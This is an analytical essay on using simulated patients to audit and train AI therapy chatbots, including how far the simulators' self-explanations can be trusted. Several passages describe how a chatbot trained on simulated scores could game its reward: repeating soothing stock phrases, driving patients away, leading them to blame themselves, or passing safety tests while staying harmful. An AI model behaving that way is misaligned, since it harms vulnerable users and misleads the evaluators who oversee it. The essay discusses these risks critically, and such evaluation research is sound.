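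Researchers can't give a person one conversation and the state of mind produced by another, so they have to estimate the missing combination statistically. Steenstra and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Stein and colleagues that examined whether readiness to change mediated the effect of a brief motivational session on injured heavy drinkers. A trial can randomly assign patients to a treatment but not to a level of readiness or hopelessness, so the analysis has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. If a drinker loses his job, for instance, he may become more hopeless and also drink more, and the hopelessness would appear to have caused the drinking. The usual method also fails if the treatment affects such a third factor, for example by encouraging him to resign.

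In a simulation, the engineer sets the scores directly, so these assumptions are much less of a problem. The mixed case could still mislead, because a despairing transcript would seldom appear with a hopelessness score of 2 in a normal run. The model might ignore the number, or treat it as a sign of sudden calm before a suicide. The engineer should therefore try the opposite combination, the redirected transcript with the high scores, to see whether it gives a similar answer.

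### Questionnaires before and after

Another approach is to measure the simulated patient's symptoms without asking it what caused them to change. In *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played people with depression, delusions or psychosis, who talked to four popular Character.AI characters, including the Joker and a demon. Each simulated patient filled in a standard clinical questionnaire before and after every conversation, with the conversation available the second time. *TherapyProbe* cites the finding that patients worsened in 34% of simulations, which is the figure for depression in one of two conversation styles. Depression worsened in 45% of simulations in the other style, and delusions worsened in over 90% in both styles.

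These rates count any increase, even a single point. For depression, clinicians regard a rise of at least five points out of 27 as meaningful. How often such a rise occurred could depend heavily on the conversation style. With one character, a manipulative chief executive called Alex Volkov, it occurred in none of the conversations in one style and in 29.2% in the other. Another part of the program steered the conversations towards sensitive topics to provoke failures.

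The rise in delusion scores was so widespread that the cause may have been something common to all the conversations. That could be the fantasy characters or the effect of answering the questionnaire again after a long chat. The researchers do not report a comparison with a harmless conversation, such as one about gardening. If scores rose just as often after that, the characters would not be the cause.

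Qiu and colleagues looked for causes afterwards by having GPT-4o play a psychologist and read the conversations in which patients had got worse. It listed problems such as a harsh tone, a lack of empathy and encouragement to withdraw from other people. This method avoids relying on the patient's own explanation, but the psychologist is another language model making plausible guesses from a transcript. The analysis also left out the conversations in which patients did not get worse, which is the same weakness as in the account of co-rumination.

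A safeguard that the researchers built provides better evidence. It reads the conversation every three turns and advises the character on how to reply. In the worse of two high-risk settings, it reduced meaningful rises in depression from 9.4% of simulations to none. The starting figure isn't very stable, since the same setting had produced such rises in 29.2% of simulations in the earlier experiment. The result still suggests that changing the character's replies can prevent the rises, as one would expect if the replies were causing them. But the advice covered tone, reasoning and the direction of the conversation together, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

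### What real conversations can add

All of this evidence comes from simulated patients, but companies that run mental health chatbots have records of conversations with real people. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they have an interest in finding it safe.

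The researchers checked whether users who mentioned suicide or self-harm received crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A language model flagged 800 conversations that might contain such content. Ash's separate safety system had already detected most of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which concerned self-harm.

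Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the automatic checks had found. Six contained suicidal or self-harm content, and all six users had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures to provide these resources probably occur in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. This figure is low partly because most conversations contain no risk. For users who do mention suicide or self-harm, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%. The 80 reviewed cases are more reassuring, but they are not a random sample of users at risk.

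In one of the three failures, a human user made an attribution like the simulated drinker's. The user, who had wanted to cut themselves that morning, wrote that "after talking with her I felt much better and the urge went away", where "her" meant Ash. The researchers counted the conversation as a failure because the chatbot had not given any crisis resources. The user may be right that it helped, but urges to self-harm also pass without help, and we can't test whether this one would have.

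The study therefore cannot test the audit's account of harm, because it measures what the chatbot provided and does not follow what happened to the users afterwards. Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging a reply only by whether it mentions a helpline. The users had also agreed to share their conversations for research, and may have trusted the product more than other users did.

The conversations do show that real people can write very differently from the audit's patients, who explained their despair at length and in vivid metaphors. One user had a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. The safety system missed later messages written only in this code, though the chatbot interpreted them correctly. A chatbot could do well with the audit's patients and still fail with someone who types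 only a black square.

To compare the simulation with human outcomes, researchers would need to measure how people felt before and after their conversations. They could ask consenting users to rate their hopelessness each time, then check whether it rose more after conversations with a lot of co-rumination. But people who are already getting worse may draw a chatbot into co-rumination, so this would not show which caused which. A trial could settle that by randomly giving some users the ordinary chatbot and others a version that gently leads them out of repetitive despair. Nobody would have to use a chatbot that the researchers had made more dangerous. If hopelessness fell by more with the new version, as the simulation had predicted, researchers would have much better reason to trust the simulation about other changes.

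### When the reply is evidence enough

Steenstra and colleagues argue that the audit is useful even if its simulated patients are unrealistic. If a chatbot co-ruminates with a simulated delusion, we can reasonably infer that it could do the same with a person. That would be evidence against releasing it.

This is a good argument, and it requires none of the four premises. A clinician can read the exchange about the torture machine and see that no therapist should write such a thing to someone in despair, without knowing why the patient's hopelessness rose or whether it rose at all. Similarly, a car maker doesn't need a realistic passenger to find a failing brake on a test track.

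But the researchers go too far when they call the danger "independent of the interlocutor". A chatbot's replies depend on what the other party has written, and the simulated patient spent many turns supplying darker and darker images. If hardly any human user would do that, the chatbot can give the dangerous reply but may almost never do so. The argument also cannot support the ranking by adverse outcomes, because the number of adverse outcomes depends on the patients' simulated lives and how long they stayed in treatment.

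It also doesn't help with replies that look harmless, such as reassurance that does damage only when repeated. To recognise that harm, a tester has to know how the message affects the patient, so an accurate explanation of the patient's changes would be most valuable in these cases. An inaccurate explanation is also hardest to spot in them, because nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

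## What clinicians, engineers and regulators gain from reading the explanations

Steenstra and colleagues intend the explanations for people who have to take action on AI therapists. Which parts of an explanation need to be accurate depends on how the reader uses it.

An engineer who has time to read only 20 of 369 transcripts can use the patients' explanations to decide where to start. Suppose 5% of all therapist messages contain a serious mistake, but 20% of the messages that patients blame for a change do. Reading the blamed messages first would find mistakes four times as fast, even if most of the attributions are false, and checking a false one takes only a few minutes. This method would miss harm that the patients never complain about, so the engineer should also read some sessions at random.

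Changing the chatbot is riskier, because the attribution then has to name what moved the score. The engineer can check this by rerunning the update. A clinician deciding whether to recommend the chatbot needs more, because the same thing also has to matter to people like her patient. She could still use the attribution to decide what to ask a patient who has tried the chatbot, such as whether it seemed to listen.

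A regulator who bars a chatbot may take it away from people with no other help, and the company will probably contest the decision. If the chatbot encouraged a suicide plan, the transcript is enough evidence and the regulator doesn't need the attribution. To act on a charge that the chatbot slowly makes patients hopeless, the regulator has to know that its messages caused the change and would do the same to people. Approving a chatbot takes even more evidence. Steenstra and colleagues describe their audit as a pre-clinical check that can find failures but is not "sufficient proof of safety for human use".

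### Nine people and a dashboard

Steenstra and colleagues built a web dashboard to find out whether such readers could use the audit. It opens with charts comparing the therapists, and users can click through to a single turn to see the simulated patient's processing behind a score. The researchers recruited nine people through the freelance site Upwork: three mental health professionals, two AI engineers, two policy experts and two red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

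After ten minutes of instruction and exploration, each participant did three tasks, with five minutes to study the data and two to answer. Clinicians had to decide whether to endorse ChatGPT MI for real patients. Engineers had to choose between Gemini MI and ChatGPT MI as the basis for a product. Policy experts had to decide whether a health system could offer any of the therapists to patients who can't get a human therapist. All participants also had to say whether they would personally use one of the non-human therapists.

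The participants gave the dashboard an average usability score of 76.67 out of 100, compared with an industry average of 68 for web pages and applications. Their agreement with nine statements about its usefulness and trustworthiness averaged 4.04 out of 5. One developer said it "helps pinpoint where and why AI is failing".

These figures measure satisfaction. Steenstra and colleagues did not score the answers to the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether anyone decided correctly or whether the explanations affected their decisions.

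The engineers' task shows why scoring would have been worthwhile. ChatGPT MI's patients had 38% more adverse outcomes than Gemini MI's over the whole course, but only about 11% more in the first week, before early dropout could distort the comparison. Gemini MI may well be the better choice, since it also had far fewer crises of decompensation, but the totals would have been a poor reason for an engineer to choose it. Similarly, one participant suggested that "perfect motivational interviewing" might cause more harm, but early dropout could explain much of the pattern behind that idea.

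Several participants were wary of simulated patients at first, but in interviews they became more trusting once the researchers described how they had validated the simulations. One red teamer withdrew an earlier criticism and called the data the most sophisticated of its kind they had seen. However, the validation did not test whether the attributions name the right causes, so it gave participants no reason to trust the attributions more. The researchers also did not measure trust before and after the description.

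Participants requested a comparison with human counsellors more often than any other feature. Without one, they could not tell whether a high rate of adverse outcomes was due to the chatbot or, in one participant's words, "true of all counselors". The attributions need the same comparison. Researchers could ask experienced counsellors to type to the simulated patients through the same program. If the simulated drinker also told the counsellors that they had ignored the struggle, the complaint would probably have more to do with the simulation than with the chatbot.

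### Do explanations help people predict a model?

A more objective test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from predicting the output the explanation accompanies. Predicting that output would be too easy with the drinker, because an attribution that mentions increased hopelessness reveals the answer.

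In January 2026, Hong and Roth ran the harder test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants first saw a question, a model's answer and an altered question, and predicted the model's answer to the altered one. In the second phase, they also saw the model's explanation. Language models wrote some of the altered questions, and the researchers produced others by, for example, replacing "all" with "some", adding a relevant fact or changing an assumption.

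The participants were 28 student volunteers, and the model was GPT-4. With explanations, the students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If attributions affect engineers in the same way, engineers who read them will become more confident but only slightly more accurate.

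Explanations seemed to help other language models far more than they helped people. Hong and Roth had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 predict the answers of three models, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 30 and 15 percentage points respectively. But these judges, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, GPT-3.5 guessed 41% of the time without explanations and 76% of the time with them, but its guesses were hardly more accurate, at 83% and 84%. If a coin toss had replaced each refusal, its overall accuracy would have risen from 63.5% to 76.3%, which is still a useful gain, but 13 points rather than the reported 31.

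The participants' notes show how an explanation can help even if its faithfulness is doubtful. In one explanation, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheap school lunches. A participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Such a prediction succeeds if the model applies the same fact to the new question, whether or not that fact affected its first answer. Similarly, the explanation "Therapist ignored my struggle" could alert an engineer that the model tends to treat neglect as hurtful. The engineer could then expect hopelessness to rise after other neglectful messages, even if something else had raised it this time.

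The notes also show how explanations mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, then wrongly predicted that the model would answer that police officers were in danger. The comparison was memorable but did not determine the model's answer.

Researchers disagree about how often explanations help. Mayne and colleagues report that explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and that models' explanations of themselves contain information an outside observer lacks. But *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not improve predictions by any of the five models making them. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they included confident, specific and often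 wrong claims about what would change the answer. The two studies used different tasks, which may account for the disagreement. The harm to strong predictors should concern experienced engineers in particular, since their own judgement is already good.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations can be "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". They call an explanation actionable if it helps people make informed decisions and take concrete action.

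Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation can be useless. A complete record of the activations behind the drinker's 5 would be faithful, but no clinician could use it. A language model can put an explanation into ordinary words and adjust it to what the reader knows. Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to weigh the result as an argument rather than read it as a literal report of the model's reasoning. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. A patient simulator could list several things in the session that might have raised the drinker's hopelessness, with the evidence for each, which would make it harder for a clinician to accept the first one without thinking.

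They call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and recommend safeguards such as a verification step. The proposal is most useful when readers can check the claim themselves. A clinician, for example, can read the transcript to see whether the therapist ignored what the drinker had said.

*From Plausible to Actionable* is an opinion paper and reports no experiment, but it describes the kind that the dashboard study lacked. Researchers would give explanations to only some people, then compare the accuracy of everyone's decisions, their confidence and the time they took. For the audit, three groups of engineers could repair the same chatbot from the same logs. One group would see the real attributions, another none, and the third attributions taken from other turns. Researchers would then test each repaired chatbot on new simulated patients. If the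 misplaced attributions led to repairs as good as the real ones did, the benefit would not come from the causes the attributions identify. Engineers might just read the logs more carefully when they have attributions.

### How a convincing explanation leads to the wrong repair

Suppose an engineer believes the drinker's attribution and tries to make the chatbot kinder by instructing it to acknowledge the patient's struggle in every message, but the score had actually risen because of the persona's belief that nothing can help. The new version would warmly agree that things are very hard whenever the patient expressed despair, and would never question the belief. Steenstra and colleagues blame this kind of co-rumination for the audit's crises of decompensation, so the engineer's change would make the chatbot more dangerous.

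People are unlikely to catch such a mistake by reading alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a study of people who judged a model's answers without being able to check them. Participants accepted more of the answers, right or wrong, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Only one format, called dual explanation, made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An engineer who reads the log without rerunning anything is in much the same position as these participants.

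Testing the repaired chatbot on the simulated patients might reveal the problem, but only if those patients get worse when a therapist agrees with their despair. If the model that plays them tends to lower their hopelessness after any warm message, the bad repair will look like a success.

### Training a chatbot on the patient's scores

Steenstra and colleagues also suggest using the simulation to train safer therapy chatbots. Training would reward a chatbot when a simulated patient's hopelessness falls or a suicide is prevented, and penalize it for simulated harm. This would change the chatbot automatically, without an engineer reading any explanation.

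Other researchers have already trained chatbots on simulated users' emotional reactions. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a method that generates several replies in the same situation and gets a simulated user's emotional reaction to each. The reward is +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. Comparing these replies removes the effect of anything that would have happened whatever the chatbot wrote, much as a rerun does.

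*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) extends the idea to whole conversations. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-Max plays users who are distressed, putting pressure on the chatbot, angry about its mistakes or meeting it for the first time. After each reply, the model writes a brief explanation, then updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion (a) and one for the user's relationship with the chatbot (t). This order is the reverse of the audit's, so a mistaken explanation could directly affect the reward.

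The reward for a single turn is

r = ½ × (fall in a)/100 + ½ × (rise in t)/100

The training then gives each turn a credit of

A + 15 × (r − r̄)

where r̄ is the average turn reward in that conversation. A measures how much better the conversation ended than other attempts at the same scenario, in standard deviations. Messages with positive credit become more likely and those with negative credit less likely. Because the formula subtracts the average, the second term adds up to zero over the conversation. It therefore shifts credit between turns without changing how the conversation as a whole compares with the other attempts.

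Suppose A is 1 and r̄ is 0.03. A soothing message reduces negative emotion by 8 points and improves the relationship by 6, so r is 0.07 and the credit is 1 + 15 × 0.04 = 1.6. Then the chatbot asks about something painful. Negative emotion rises by 10 points and the relationship stays the same, so r is −0.05 and the credit is 1 + 15 × (−0.08) = −0.2. Training makes the chatbot less likely to ask the question, even though the conversation went well and the question may have helped. This is a serious drawback for therapy, where temporary distress can be part of getting better.

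The method works very well by its own measure, a scale from −100 to 100 on which zero means that the user ended up no better or worse. It raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from −22.4 to +22.4. When Zhu and colleagues removed the turn-by-turn reward and trained only on the final outcome, the model's score reached just −4.9.

Consistent errors in the simulated patient can undermine this kind of training, because the chatbot learns to exploit them. Random errors do limited damage, since they mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations. Suppose the simulated drinker's hopelessness falls whenever the chatbot writes "That sounds exhausting", whether or not it fits. The chatbot will learn to write it constantly, and its scores will improve. The model that made the mistake also writes the attributions, so they may well describe the chatbot as understanding. A clinician who read only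 the attributions would think the chatbot had become a better therapist, even though real drinkers might find the repetition maddening.

To see how much their models had learned about Qwen3-Max in particular, Zhu and colleagues tested them with a second simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Chatbot | Score with Qwen3-Max, used in training | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | −22.4 | −23.7 |
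| Qwen3-8B after training | +22.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | +28.7 | +18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, for comparison | +23.0 | +24.0 |

Most of the improvement remained when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Qwen3-Max as the simulator, so the models had learned more than how to score well with one simulator. But while the larger trained model scored higher than all 15 models on the researchers' leaderboard with Qwen3-Max, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored lower than seven of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself.

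This comparison would not reveal errors that both simulators share. Zhu and colleagues looked for such errors by collecting more than 4,000 human judgements of which of two chatbots had handled a scenario better. The human ranking of the 15 models broadly agreed with the simulators' rankings, but people ranked Gemini 3 Flash second, while the simulators ranked it eighth and tenth. People seemed to like that Gemini models put themselves on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together". Training a chatbot on either simulator would reward this behaviour less.

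Using a newer model to play the patient may not help. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with the results of 15 human studies. Twelve models averaged only 50 to 64 out of 100 for agreement with the human results, and newer and larger models did not reliably score higher. The subject was online security and privacy, so the scores are only weak evidence about how well models simulate therapy patients.

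*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) describes a chatbot that teaches patients about their hospital discharge notes. A simulated patient takes a comprehension test after the conversation, and the result is the chatbot's reward. This reward is easier to check than one based on a simulated drinker's hopelessness, because the developers can mark the answers against the notes. Even so, the model playing the patient might pass using medical knowledge it already had.

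The audit's own outcomes would be particularly risky to use as a training reward. A chatbot trained to minimise total adverse outcomes could learn to drive patients away after one session, because nothing more can happen to them in the simulation once they have left. If the reward counted only the events that patients attribute to therapy, the chatbot could improve its score by leading patients to blame themselves.

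Steenstra and colleagues warn that developers could optimise chatbots to pass safety tests yet leave them capable of harm in new situations, and they want clinicians to review the results. The clinicians should read transcripts of conversations with patients simulated by a model that the developers did not use in training, because tricks the chatbot learned in training are less likely to work on those patients.

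## Simulators that compute the cause instead of asking for it

In the audit, the same model sets the hopelessness score and explains it, so checking an explanation means rerunning the update many times. A designer can avoid this by having an ordinary program, rather than the language model, update the score by a fixed rule. The rule and its inputs then account for every change, and anyone with the log can repeat the arithmetic. The language model still reads the messages and writes the replies.

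### A stance that adds up

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent for simulated debates. The agent's stance on a proposition such as "We should introduce compulsory voting" is a single number from −1 (complete opposition) to +1 (complete support).

When a message arrives, a language model breaks it into separate claims and marks each one as for or against the proposition. The program stores each claim with a strength from 0 to 1, which comes from either a language model or a smaller classifier trained on people's ratings of arguments. If a new claim nearly repeats an earlier one on the same side, only the stronger of the two stays active, so an opponent gains nothing by repetition. The program then computes the stance from all the active claims and turns it into one of ten instructions about how strongly to argue. A language model writes the reply using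 that instruction, some of the stored claims and the recent conversation, but it cannot change the stance directly.

The rule is

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

S = 2σ(L) − 1

The sum Σ runs over the active claims, numbered i. For each claim, pᵢ is +1 if it supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, sᵢ is its strength, γᵢ is its weight, and ln is the natural logarithm. The total, L, is 0 when the two sides balance and has no upper or lower limit. The logistic function, σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^−L), converts L to a number between 0 and 1, and the second equation rescales that number to the stance S, which lies between −1 and +1. The weight γᵢ equals a (anchoring) for claims the agent held before the debate and u (uptake) for claims that come up during it. A stubborn agent has high anchoring and low uptake.

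Suppose the drinker's proposition is "I can stop drinking" and both weights are 1. The drinker starts with one opposing claim of strength 0.5, that every earlier attempt has failed, so L is −ln 1.5 ≈ −0.41 and the stance is −0.20. The therapist then mentions that the drinker stayed sober for three weeks in the spring, a supporting claim of strength 0.8. This adds ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59, which raises L to 0.18 and the stance to +0.09. If an engineer deactivates the record of this claim, the stance returns to exactly −0.20, so that record accounts for the whole change. One calculation is enough to show this because the rule is deterministic.

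The weights are also part of the explanation. With an uptake of 0.2, the same remark would have moved the stance only to −0.13, and the drinker would have stayed pessimistic because of a setting the designer chose.

### Does the agent follow its stance?

A computed stance is useful only if it affects what the agent writes. To test this, Yang and colleagues set the stance to each of 21 values on ten propositions and had GPT-4o-mini write three replies at each value. Another model rated the stance of each reply without seeing the assigned number. The correlation between assigned and rated stance was 0.959. The conditions were easy, since no conversation history or stored arguments competed with the instruction. No humans rated the replies.

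The weights also worked as intended. In 15-round debates on compulsory voting, GPT-4o-mini agents started at +0.93 and ended at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2, but at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. With two other models, the agents with the highest uptake ended below −0.95. Raising the anchoring from 0.2 to 1 changed GPT-4o-mini's final stance from −0.37 to +0.80, partly because more strongly anchored agents also started with more support for the proposition.

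These debates used an older version of the program. When a stronger claim replaced a near-duplicate, that version marked the old claim as inactive but did not subtract its contribution or add the new one's. The active claims in the log therefore no longer added up to the stance, and an engineer who relied on them would have explained the stance wrongly. A newer version recomputes the sum from scratch. This kind of fault is easier to find than an unfaithful sentence, because anyone can add up the list and compare the total with the stance.

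The method of updating also affects how a debate turns out. In another experiment, two agents started on opposite sides, at +0.75 and −0.75. After 15 rounds, a model that rated their replies put the Belief Engine agents 0.53 apart on average. Agents that had only been told to reconsider their own stance were 1.12 apart. The experiment doesn't show which result is more humanlike.

### The rule and 2,495 people

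Yang and colleagues compared the rule with records of online discussions in which 2,495 participants had privately given their opinions before and after. The program started from each person's first opinion, processed the messages the person had received, and computed a final stance. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Participants | Number | Error if we assume no change | Error of the rule |
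|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved in the direction of the arguments they received | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against those arguments | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0 | 0.006 |

Across all the people studied, the rule did only about 5% better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. The results for the separate groups make the rule look better than it is. The researchers sorted people by how their opinions had changed, which is possible only once the outcome is known, and then fitted different weights to each group.

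The rule does not explain why 400 of the 1,116 people who changed their minds moved against the arguments they had received. It worked best for them with an uptake near zero, which means the messages had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that social context, people's interpretation of the messages, or arguments that the program failed to extract could be responsible. A drinker who becomes more hopeless after sound encouragement would be a similar case, and an audit of harm most needs to explain such patients.

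A rule that predicts a person's final opinion correctly may still be wrong about how they reached it. For 958 of 2,441 participants, the researchers found two pairs of weights that produced the same final stance from the same messages. In 869 of these cases, the two paths differed by at least 0.20 at some point. One pair could describe a person who barely responds to arguments and the other a person who responds strongly, and opinions collected only before and after the messages are not enough to distinguish them.

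### Computing what a patient will reveal

A patient's trust in the therapist can be computed in a similar way. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) presents a simulated patient who opens up as a trainee therapist shows more skill. After each message from the trainee, language models give scores from 0 to 2 for three aspects of empathy (interpretation, emotional reaction and reflection) and for exploration, which includes open questions. The program then adds this amount to a running total:

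0.2 × (0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration + noise)

The patient can discuss personal matters once the total reaches 4.5, and the most sensitive ones once it reaches 10. The program leaves each set of topics out of the prompt until then. Ignoring the noise, a message that scores 2 only for exploration adds 1.23 points, while one that scores 2 only for reflection adds 0.43. The weight of 3 has some basis in how patients behave, because it approximates a result from a statistical model of about 2,000 hours of real therapy.

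The program logs the noise as well as the scores, so a rerun can use the same noise. The researchers recomputed every turn with different weights and compared the results with a language model's ratings of how much the patient had revealed. Results from the original weights matched the ratings on 65% of turns, and results from equal weights matched 10.5 percentage points less often. The comparison favours the original weights because the patient's replies were written with those weights in use, so it is better evidence that such reruns are practical than that the weights are right.

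The 65% also means that on about a third of turns, the patient seemed to reveal more or less than the computed level called for, so the log does not fully explain those replies. A more serious limitation for an audit is that the total hardly ever falls, and then only through noise, so the simulated patient cannot be used to detect a chatbot that damages trust.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) allows for such setbacks. One of its simulated users is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to marry. She complains about them straight away, but doesn't admit that she would like a partner until she feels accurately heard. She can reveal her fear that nobody will ever want her only at the highest of five levels of trust, and may not do so even then. A model assigns each of the chatbot's replies to one of eight classes, and a fixed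 table gives the new level of trust. This is a state machine, a program that moves between a small number of states by explicit rules.

Because the table is published, a clinician can dispute it without running the simulator. At the highest level of trust, for example, lecturing the user lowers trust by one level, while a bland reply lowers it by three. Many clinicians would probably want a lecture to lower it more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the literature they draw on has no direct counterpart to their rule for bland replies.

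However, the state machine does not run while the released simulator is talking to a chatbot. The researchers used it to write training conversations, and a language model learned the behaviour from them. In a smaller version, removing the descriptions of the levels from the prompt made no detectable difference to how the model's disclosures depended on the chatbot's behaviour. A researcher can classify the replies afterwards and work out what the table would have allowed, but this doesn't show what caused the model to disclose something. The classification is also unreliable, with agreement of 0.427 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

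The table only partly matches how people behave. In 999 real conversations with a companion chatbot, people revealed deep material more often after reaching the level that the table requires. But progress through the levels did not reliably predict how deep a person's disclosures would eventually become. When the model judged the two speakers separately, the apparent link shrank from 0.490 to 0.150, a value that could be due to chance.

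### A separate judge with a fixed key

In *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), one model plays the user and another judges the chatbot's replies. One simulated user is Lin Xiaoyue, a 23-year-old who has left her job to study for an entrance exam and wants someone to see why it matters to her. Three numbers represent how far she is from feeling understood, emotionally accepted and motivated. The judge rates progress and setbacks on each, and must support every rating with a quotation and a reason. A fixed key then converts the ratings into points: 1 for modest progress, 3 for major progress, −2 for a setback, and −4 or −5 for a severe one.

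Suppose the chatbot recognises how exhausted she is, then tells her that her dream is worthless and she should find a job. The judge might record modest emotional progress and a severe setback to her motivation. The program would add 1 to her emotional score and subtract 5 from her motivational score, and the log would show which words the judge quoted for each change.

The key fully explains how the ratings changed the scores, but the judge's reasons for its ratings are still a model's explanations of its own output. The words it quotes may not be what led it to choose the severe rating. Even so, a separate judge doesn't have to keep a character consistent, and an engineer can test it without rerunning the whole conversation.

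When the researchers kept 251 replies the same but changed what the user needed, the judge's overall score fell in 72.5% of cases, though the median fall was only 0.17 points. When they replaced 98 replies with flattery, slogans or jargon, the score fell in 81.6% of cases, by a median of 4.68 points. The scores therefore depend on the user's needs as well as on the chatbot's wording. These tests do not show whether the judge's stated reasons are faithful.

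In a pilot study, people read a description of a user and rated the chatbot's replies as if they were that user. The raters disagreed so much that the researchers did not use their ratings as a standard for checking the scores.

### The case for traceable agents

Li and colleagues make a general case for agents whose conclusions can be traced through intermediate beliefs, and whose beliefs change consistently when circumstances do. Their main concern is simulations of the public, which planners might use to find out why people oppose a policy and what would change their minds. An agent that produces a believable opinion without any underlying beliefs cannot answer either question.

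They propose to build these agents from interviews. In their example, a person says that people would worry less about privacy if they knew how surveillance data was used. The program turns this into an arrow from transparency to privacy concern in a graph of the person's beliefs. If a planner sets transparency to high, the probability of privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and that of opposing surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. The planner can follow the arrows to see why. The numbers illustrate the proposal and are not experimental results.

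Li and colleagues consider the objection that an agent that makes up reasons afterwards may be realistic, since people do this too. They reply that human justifications, however imperfect, rest on memories, values and beliefs about causes, whereas a language model has no such structure on which to base its justifications.

This is a good reason to give simulated people a consistent set of beliefs, but it does not make their explanations correct. The students who wrongly said that the messy crib had added to the story's impact were probably drawing on a real belief about what moves people. An interviewer would have recorded an arrow from the crib to the students' distress, and the resulting agent would have been wrong even though its reasoning was completely traceable. A graph built from interviews shows how people explain their changes, which may differ from how those changes happen.

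### What the rule still leaves to a model

All these designs need a language model to turn words into numbers, and the arithmetic can't correct the model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues checked this step on 100 single arguments. The strongest extracted claim was on the right side of the debate 96.9% of the time. But the strengths that a language model assigned barely correlated with people's ratings of the arguments' quality (0.089). The classifier's correlation was much higher, at 0.720, on arguments from the same collection as its training data.

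The model also split 20 of the 100 arguments into several claims. If it split the therapist's remark about the three sober weeks into two claims of strength 0.8, and the program did not detect that they were near-duplicates, the drinker's stance would rise to +0.37 instead of +0.09. If the model left the remark whole but gave it a strength of 0.4, the stance would be −0.03. In each case the log would show exactly how the program computed the stance, but nothing in it would show that the input was wrong.

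A simple rule can also leave out something important about patients. The Belief Engine adds up claims separately, so a claim has the same effect on L whatever else the agent believes. This means it can't represent advice that causes despair only in a patient convinced that nothing can help. A designer could add a term for that combination, but would have to think of it first. An advantage of the audit's approach is that a language model that sets the scores itself might have learned such combinations from human writing without anyone listing them.

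### A hybrid for the drinker

A hybrid design would use a language model to read the messages and write the replies, and a rule to change the scores. Pandora, the simulator by Xiao and colleagues, already divides the work in roughly this way. For the drinker, the log of each turn should contain:

- the therapist's message, with the words that the model classified and the strength it gave them
- the old scores, the contribution of each item, any random numbers, and the new scores
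- the versions of the models, prompts and rule
- the drinker's own belief about what happened, which is allowed to be wrong
- the reply.

The log might show that the dismissive sentence added 0.1 to hopelessness, while the advice to abstain, combined with the belief that nothing can help, added 0.7. The drinker's own belief could still be "Therapist ignored my struggle."

The engineer could then test each part separately. To check the reading, she would have the model classify the same message and reworded versions of it many times. If the strength it assigned to the dismissive sentence varied widely, that sentence's contribution to the score would mean little. To check the rule, she would remove one item and recompute the score, which takes no calls to a language model. To check the writing, she would keep the conversation the same, change hopelessness from 5 to 3, and see whether the reply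 changed. If it did not, the score would not explain the patient's behaviour.

Recomputing an old session shows how the scores would have differed with the therapist's and patient's messages unchanged. To find out whether a repaired chatbot does less harm, the engineer would still have to run new sessions.

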